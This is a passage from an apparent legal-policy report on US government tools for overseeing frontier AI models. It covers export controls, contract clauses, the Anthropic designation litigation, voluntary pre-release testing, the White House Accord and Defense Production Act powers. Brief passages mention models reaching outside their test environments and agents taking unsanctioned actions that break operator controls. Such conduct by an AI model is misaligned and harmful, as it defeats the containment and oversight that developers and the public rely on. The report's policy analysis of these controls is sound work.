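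Publishing the letters would not have told developers which models the government would restrict. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests the government might apply. It could restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that available models don't, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, however common that capability is. Anthropic's defense, that rival models could find the same flaws, is a good answer under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer notes that the second test is easier to administer, since officials don't have to track what every other model can do. It would also cover nearly every frontier model.

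CAISI already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the leading developers. But Hoefer points out that the government has no published standard linking test results to restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set one by creating a temporary 0Y521 entry on the control list, with technical criteria that apply to every developer. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

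For now the letter supports a system of voluntary review. President Trump's order of June 2 invited developers to share models with the government before release and, as the R Street Institute notes, ruled out mandatory licensing. At the hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. A developer that declines voluntary review therefore has to consider that it might face a compulsory license, even though no rule connects the two.

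The threat depends on whether a developer happens to be able to verify its customers' nationality. The June 12 letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve US citizens, who lost access only because the company couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. A developer that verified each customer's nationality could obey the same letter and keep selling its model to Americans. It would still lose its foreign customers and the work of many of its engineers, which is a heavy penalty. But a dangerous model would remain available to hundreds of millions of people in the United States, and any of them could pass its answers on.

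## Attaching conditions to federal contracts and funding

The federal government can use a contract to stop a developer from selling a model to Americans, which export controls cannot do. It can require developers that want to sell to it to report their training runs, or to wait for a review before releasing a model. These terms bind only the companies that sign, and courts limit what the President can ask them to sign. In 2026 the government went beyond setting contract terms and tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its private business after the company refused a term.

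### How the President sets contract terms

The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940) that the government can generally choose its suppliers and decide the terms on which it buys. The President sets terms for every agency at once under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. It lets him "prescribe policies and directives" to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services.

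Courts have traditionally required a "reasonably close nexus" between the President's order and that purpose. In practice, the government has to explain how the order would help it buy better or more cheaply. The link can be indirect. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit let President Carter require large contractors to follow his wage and price guidelines, because lower inflation would eventually reduce the government's costs. But in *Liberty Mutual Insurance Co. v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit found the link too weak when the Labor Department tried to impose contractors' affirmative action duties on an insurer that merely sold those contractors workers' compensation policies.

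*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls the nexus test lenient and says courts would probably uphold an executive order that put AI safety conditions in all AI-related federal contracts.

The government usually applies such an order through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. When the FAR prescribes a clause for a type of contract, contracting officers must insert it in every new contract of that type. Bullock and colleagues give the example of sellers of refrigerators and air conditioners, who had to accept detailed reporting duties for ozone-depleting chemicals. A clause can also require a contractor to pass the same terms on to its subcontractors, which is important for AI because agencies often get models through other companies. The Department of War, for example, used Anthropic's model Claude through partner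 platforms.

A new FAR clause normally requires public notice and comment, but agencies can act sooner by authorizing temporary deviations from the standard text. Existing contracts are harder to change, because the contractor usually has to agree. A contractor that breaks a clause can lose the contract. If it lies about its compliance to get paid, it can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

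The government already uses contracts to set terms for AI models. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral (Executive Order 14319). In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Contract terms can therefore remove a developer's safety restrictions as well as add new ones.

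### Where the vaccine cases drew the line

The litigation over President Biden's Executive Order 14042 is the best guide to the limits of the Procurement Act. The order, issued in September 2021, required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that vaccinated workers would be absent less often, so contractors would finish their work faster and at lower cost. That argument is reasonable under the traditional test.

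Three federal appeals courts nevertheless ruled against the order at a preliminary stage. In August 2022, the Eleventh Circuit found no support for a vaccination requirement in more specific procurement statutes. That December, the Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine and found no clear authorization from Congress. It worried that the government's reasoning would also let a President make contractors' employees lose weight, since healthier people miss less work.

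In January 2023, the Sixth Circuit read the act as letting the President make the government's purchasing more efficient, but not its contractors' operations. This is the most useful distinction for an AI clause, because a term about the product an agency is buying is much easier to defend than a term about the rest of the supplier's business.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023 and upheld the order, reasoning that the President was acting as a customer, not a regulator. President Biden revoked the order the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

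Courts remained divided in later cases about a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in 2024, but the Fifth Circuit upheld it in 2025. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is especially relevant to AI because the circuit includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

### A tracking clause and a licensing clause

The table outlines two possible clauses for companies that supply frontier models to agencies, directly or through a cloud provider. The first four terms would track models, and the others would license them. The last column estimates how each would fare under the nexus test after the vaccine cases.

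| Term | Link to what the government buys | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over safety and reliability test results before an agency uses a model | Shows whether the product works | Strong |
| Report stolen weights or newly found weaknesses within three days | Protects government systems that use the model | Strong |
| Give notice of training runs above 10^26 operations for models meant for government use | Helps agencies plan for replacements | Good |
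| Give notice of every other run above 10^26 operations | Indirect | Doubtful |
| Deliver no model to an agency before government testers approve it | Ordinary inspection of a purchase | Strong |
| Release no model above 10^26 operations to anyone before government testers approve it | Indirect | Weak |
| Buy no models from developers that reject these terms | Depends on whether the purchase is for government work | Weak for private work |

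There is a practical case for requiring notice of some training runs. According to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Department of War and its cloud providers test before deploying. An agency that depends on Claude therefore has a reason to ask when the next version is coming. That reason doesn't apply to a model the developer will never offer the government.

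A contract term banning public release without approval would come closest to a true license. The government could argue that a dangerous public model would help criminals attack federal computers, which the government would then have to pay to defend. Under *Kahn*, indirectly saving that money might be enough to justify the term. But the same argument would support a rule on nearly anything a contractor sells, and the courts that rejected the vaccine order objected to that sort of reasoning.

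Bullock and colleagues were more optimistic. They suggested amending the FAR to stop contractors from publishing any sufficiently advanced model before a safety review. They also suggested banning contractors from dealing with companies that don't follow the conditions. They called this ban novel and aggressive but likely to hold up in court. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the vaccine rulings if the ban covers work unrelated to the government.

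A narrower release term would have a better chance. It could cover only models that an agency also uses, and let the government delay publication of the weights until it has checked whether releasing them would expose its own systems to attack. This would protect something the government has bought, but it would leave most releases unlicensed.

### Why grants are harder

The Procurement Act covers what the government buys, so it does not give the President the same power over grants, which fund someone else's research or project. The Constitution's Spending Clause gives Congress the power to attach conditions to grants. An executive order that adds a condition to a grant therefore needs support in the statute that created the grant program.

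Many of those statutes give agencies a lot of discretion, which they can use to favor applicants with good safety practices. Executive Order 14110 used research funding in a similar way. It led to a framework for synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers, and federally funded researchers were expected to follow the framework when buying synthetic DNA. But conditions on university grants would do little to help the government supervise frontier models, because the leading developers are companies funded by investment and sales.

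### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic had sold Claude to defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 it won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall, the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

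On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the DPA to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

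A formal designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 followed on March 3. Congress passed that law to protect national security systems from the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the designation and both announcements. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude, or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier.

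### What the California court held

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

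The government said it would have designated Anthropic even without Amodei's public criticism, because the contract terms had made it distrust the company. Lin found the evidence against this overwhelming. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In the only memorandum explaining the designation, an official wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, the same official told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

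The other holdings give a more general picture of what the government may do to a supplier:

- **The ban on private dealings:** The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.
- **The designation:** Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage. A supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.
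- **The procedure:** Hegseth asserted that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that he had considered any. The required risk assessment also came from the wrong official, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.
- **Due process:** The government branded an American company a security threat and barred it from federal work without first giving it notice and a chance to respond.

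Anthropic argued that the President had no power at all to tell agencies to stop using its products, but Lin found that it hadn't shown this. She still blocked agencies from carrying out his directive because it was retaliatory and denied the company due process. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she canceled the designation and made the injunction permanent the same day.

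The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Final judgment normally makes such an appeal moot, so the government would need to appeal the August judgment within 60 days. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no further action in the California case after the permanent injunction. The appeal period had about two weeks left in mid-October, and it is unclear whether the government appealed.

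### The ruling in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges to that designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, citing deference to military decisions during the conflict with Iran. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

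The main difference was the wording of the statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system supported by Claude would fail to respond when needed.

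The courts also disagreed about retaliation, which the difference in statutes doesn't explain. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that reading, since it came two days before Amodei's public refusal and demanded only that Anthropic accept the term. But Anthropic had already been publicly criticizing the government's position for weeks, and a contract dispute alone doesn't explain a ban on unrelated private business. Lin reviewed that ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from defense work.

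In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer shares her concern and asks, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by warning that it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills.

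Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The exclusion stands until the court rules otherwise. Contractors covered by it may have to find and report any Anthropic products they use in government work, and stop using them there if the department tells them to.

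### What this means for a licensing clause

The government may choose what it buys, and neither court suggested that it must buy Claude. But Lin did not let it use procurement law to punish a supplier for criticism or to control dealings unrelated to its contracts. The D.C. Circuit's decision weakens the protection against punishment for criticism, because it lets the department exclude a company for the limits built into its model, but it does not revive the ban on unrelated business.

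To support a licensing regime through contract terms, an official would therefore do best to write the terms in advance, apply them to every supplier, and limit the penalty for refusal to the loss of government work. FASCSA would be an awkward way to enforce them, because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning depends on what Anthropic did to its product's function, and a developer that refuses to share test results hasn't changed how its model works.

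A developer can also decline federal money. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, a small sum for a company of its size. During the negotiations, the company repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. But it feared losing all its business with agencies and defense contractors, which it estimated would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government could lawfully threaten only part of that business.

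A clause could cover a contractor's parent and sister companies, so a developer couldn't avoid it by selling to the government through a subsidiary that trains no models. The clause still wouldn't apply to a developer with no government business, which could train a frontier model and publish the weights without breaking any contract.

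## Reviewing models by agreement before release

A developer without federal contracts can still agree to show officials a model before releasing it, and several leading American developers have done so since 2024. Unlike an export control, an agreement can cover purely domestic sales. It can also delay publication of the model's weights.

Agreements can do several things a licensing regime would do. Government testers can get early access to a model and look for dangerous capabilities. The developer can release the model in stages, to selected partners before the public, and can hire outside auditors to check its safety controls. But an agreement gives the government no legal power to block a release, so its effectiveness depends largely on what the developer expects to happen if it refuses to cooperate.

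### The testing agreements since 2024

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed the first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company that set the terms of access to major new models. The institute could test models before and after public release, but the memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

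The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept the testing program. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

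By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model can do, which matters if someone later bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

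The center is small for this work. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* puts its budget at $10 million a year. The article also says the center has no permanent director, has published none of its regular safety assessments since August, and has staff who report informally to a White House office. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so these claims need some caution.

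The center still publishes some material. In October the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the center and two security agencies issued guidance on incidents during training and testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the center to measure how models handle requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Neither publication shows outsiders what government testers found in a particular model, as the missing assessments would.

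### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump added a more formal review with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It applies only to "covered frontier models", those whose "advanced cyber capabilities" exceed a threshold that officials set through a classified testing process.

A developer therefore can't tell from public documents whether the order covers its model, whereas it could with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The definition also leaves out other dangers, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws would fall outside it.

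The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the process. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, and several White House officials. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, after consulting some of the same officials. The order's section on frontier models doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI holds the testing agreements.

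Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on March 31, for example, the government's access could begin on March 1. The order doesn't specify how long only partners should have the model. That period is meant to let defenders, such as banks and utilities, find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers can use the same model to exploit them.

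Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This states the policy clearly but gives developers little legal protection. It limits only what officials may do under that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give agencies. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not win a lawsuit simply by showing that officials had made the framework compulsory.

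### The unpublished framework

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, according to an official, the administration finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. The White House invited companies to a briefing on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, although the order had called for officials to design the framework with developers. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

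The White House did not disclose the framework, the measures it would use to test models, or when testing would begin, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It still had not released the framework on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test would show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But those reasons don't apply to the length of the review, how a developer can challenge a result, or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. A small developer that missed the briefing would need these details to decide whether to take part.

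The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for funding. Adding an assessor would take time and money. Under the proposal, the government would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

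### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a similar review in June, about five weeks before the framework was ready. It showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. On June 26, it released the model in a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement and a post by Sam Altman, who called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day.

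Officials wanted the smaller release while they evaluated security concerns, according to reports cited by HSF Kramer (2026). On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

The order describes officials helping to choose early partners, but does not mention them approving the later public release. If the Axios report is accurate, OpenAI waited for that approval anyway.

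### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a license, because the government now sets the standards for frontier models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. It attributes this mainly to pressure from the June 12 export controls on Anthropic, which came two weeks before OpenAI's limited preview. HSF Kramer agrees that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer not to take part.

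The administration says developers choose to cooperate. The order disclaims licensing, and the White House's fact sheet on it, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits the President with eliminating his predecessor's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". OpenAI also said it was acting on a request. No published order required it to wait, and no known rule would have made a full release on June 26 illegal.

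A company might also accept such a request for its own reasons. Twelve days is a short delay, and a developer would suffer far more if its model helped criminals attack a hospital than if it launched late. Good relations with a large customer and regulator are also valuable. OpenAI's compliance therefore doesn't prove that it feared a penalty, though Altman's message shows that the company would have preferred to launch.

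Anthropic's case is harder to fit into either account. HSF Kramer reports that the company gave the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks before Commerce imposed export controls. If so, cooperating with the review did not protect it from them. But if David Sacks is right that Anthropic later refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, the controls look more like a penalty for refusing, though Commerce says it acted because the model was dangerous.

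The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a developer that refused a request over a model that worried officials, then released it on its own schedule without receiving an is-informed letter, losing federal contracts or facing a new investigation. No such case is publicly known. A refusal over a harmless model would not be enough, because officials would lose nothing by ignoring it.

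A penalty after a developer refuses review would not by itself show that the review is compulsory, since the government might have restricted the same model even if the developer had cooperated. The review would look compulsory if two models had similar test results and the government restricted only the one whose developer had not taken part. Other useful evidence would be the text of the August framework, the messages between officials and OpenAI in June, and what happens when a review period ends before officials are satisfied.

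On present evidence, GPT-5.6 went through a process very close to licensing. The company held back the model, the government reviewed it, and the company released it after getting approval. It is less certain that every developer now needs such approval, especially one that can verify its customers' nationality and sell only to Americans.

An informal system also makes favoritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which officials give one political party early access to a model as a "trusted partner" while refusing the other, or delay one company's model while letting a competitor launch. Under formal licensing, officials would have to decide on each application, and a company could compare their decision with those on its rivals' applications. A telephone request may leave no public record, so the public might never learn that officials had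 asked for a delay.

The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure and review by courts.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 covers how developers supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

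The accord contains four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints in full. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure the models don't hack other systems. It also promises to have an internal team check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

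These promises came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls can apply before a model's release, and even before the developer's own staff use it widely. But the four commitments alone provide neither tracking nor licensing. The auditors report to the company's board, and the commitments don't require the company to send the audit findings to the government or wait for anyone's approval.

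President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies were already taking versions of some of the steps, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). KIOS also quotes skeptics, including Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

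On October 4, the President announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to study the risks and existing laws and recommend what the government should do. That period ends around February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement.

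Nothing released when the Force was created gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. But after the Force's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton said it had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure companies carried out their commitments, as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

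The Force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Commitment | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
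| Internal checking team | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since each company should have an auditor by January 1. But the accord leaves the companies to work out common standards together for what the auditors should test, and the minimum standards are due a month after the auditors start.

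An auditor could begin with the ten voluntary practices that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published on October 16. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that they cover incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks its operator's controls. Under the practices, a developer should limit the agent's access, be able to shut it down quickly, and start or resume a training run only when its leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment. The practices also include notifying the government of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. If the companies adopted notification as a common standard, the accord would create a limited form of tracking.

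### Antitrust law and section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The companies promised in the accord to meet regularly to set safety standards, but antitrust law limits what they can agree to. Sharing methods for testing models is usually low-risk. A joint promise not to release a model before a certain date, however, could look like an agreement among competitors to restrict supply, and a customer could sue for triple damages. Informal encouragement from the White House would not be a safe defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that officials' knowledge and acquiescence excused price-fixing by oil companies.

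Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among private companies to help provide for the national defense. A company sued or prosecuted under federal or similar state antitrust law has a defense if it was developing or carrying out an approved agreement and followed its terms, unless it acted in order to violate antitrust law. This defense is stronger than the promise not to prosecute that Bullock and colleagues considered, because such a promise would not stop private lawsuits.

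The sponsoring official has to complete several steps:

- **Find a threat:** The President, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated power, finds conditions that may directly threaten the national defense or preparations for it.
- **Get permission to start:** A delegated official consults the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval.
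- **Hold supervised meetings:** The sponsor announces meetings to develop the agreement at least seven days ahead, chairs them and keeps a full transcript. They are open to interested people unless the subject justifies closing them.
- **Justify the agreement:** The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably do the job, and publish that finding.

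An agreement lasts for up to five years unless the government renews it. The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission monitor the companies while it is in force.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to set up an agreement that let competing manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate under its supervision. President Trump delegated the power for that purpose on March 27, 2020, FEMA held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect on August 17. This took just under five months, even though the need for the supplies was widely accepted. FEMA then wrote more detailed plans for particular goods, such as protective equipment and test kits.

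The government does not appear to have approved a section 708 agreement for frontier AI. Neither the June order nor the accord's four commitments mention the section. An approved agreement would also be hard to miss, because the Attorney General's finding has to appear in the Federal Register.

An agreement among AI developers could let them share the results of dangerous-capability tests, warn each other about ways around safeguards, and use the same outside auditors. It would be easier to justify than a joint pause, which would restrict competition much more directly. A pause would also be an unusual use of a section that the government has mainly used to increase supplies and organize transport. The Attorney General would need to explain why separate reviews of each model could not provide the same protection.

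Section 708 would still be available if the act lapsed, because Congress exempted it from the expiry date. Its procedures would also make more information public than the administration has released about the August framework. But section 708 does not require any company to join an agreement. A developer could stay out of an approved pause and launch its model while its competitors waited, without facing any penalty under the section.

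## Powers to seize, stop or enjoin under other statutes

If a developer declines every voluntary review, the government may be able to use an older statute to redirect the company's supplies, close its facilities or take it to court. Congress wrote these statutes for metal shortages, dishonest sellers, nuclear secrets and germ weapons, so government lawyers would have to interpret most of them broadly to cover a frontier model. Title I of the DPA could apply most broadly, because every frontier model depends on chips and data centers.

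### Priorities and allocations under Title I

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* gives the President two powers. He can require a company to put contracts he considers necessary for the national defense ahead of its other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in the manner and on the conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

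Agencies use the priorities power routinely. Their orders carry one of two ratings, DO or DX, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6*. A DO order comes before any unrated order, and a DX order comes before both. If the Pentagon placed a DX order for chips that Nvidia had promised to a cloud provider, Nvidia would have to fill the Pentagon's order first. The act would protect Nvidia from a claim for damages by the cloud provider.

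A priority order doesn't stop anyone from buying the remaining chips. A licensing system would therefore need the allocation power, which could reserve chips for developers that meet licensing requirements. Bullock and colleagues also suggest that the government could order other developers to put different work ahead of training dangerous models.

The Commerce Department already has regulations for allocation orders. One type, an allotment, sets the maximum amount of a material that someone may use for a given purpose. Suppose Commerce allowed each unapproved developer 5,000 H100 chips for training and let approved developers buy as many as they liked. An unapproved developer's 5,000 chips would take about 585 days to perform 10^26 operations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

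A limit on new chips would hardly slow a company that already owns hundreds of thousands, but the President could try to allocate capacity in existing data centers. The act defines "facilities" to include buildings and services relating to their use, which describes a data center fairly well. He couldn't confiscate the centers under Title I, since Congress let the act's separate power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

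The main obstacle is section 101(b), which requires the President to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significantly disrupting normal distribution. He could make the first finding for advanced chips. The second would be much harder, because the Pentagon can get the chips it needs with priority orders, and wanting to keep chips from careless developers doesn't show that defense needs are going unmet.

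The government could answer that preventing an attack is a defense need. Bullock and colleagues cite guidance from the committee that coordinates use of the act. The guidance lists terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics among the threats Title I can address. This helps to show a defense purpose, but it doesn't replace the missing finding about supply. The Davidson amendment of June 2026 would also have limited control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

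### How presidents have used Title I

During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production, but it has barely used the power since. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies relied mainly on priority orders, which they used to get N95 masks and ventilators on a government timetable and to get equipment and chemicals for vaccine development.

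The sources disagree about whether allocation played any part. Bullock and colleagues wrote that nobody had used it since the end of the Cold War. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that both the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader Title I powers to redirect medical supplies. An April 2020 order supports him on the Trump administration. In it, the Federal Emergency Management Agency allocated certain masks and gloves to domestic use and required exporters to get its approval before sending them abroad. That was a form of licensing under Title I, but it addressed an obvious shortage and restricted exports, not domestic sales.

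Officials have recently been cautious about using compulsion, even for weapons production. In June 2026, when the war against Iran was straining munitions stocks, the President invoked the DPA's provision on voluntary agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

Hegseth's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic is the closest the government has publicly come to using Title I on a frontier model. Reports differed on what he threatened to do. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported a threat to use the software without the company's agreement.

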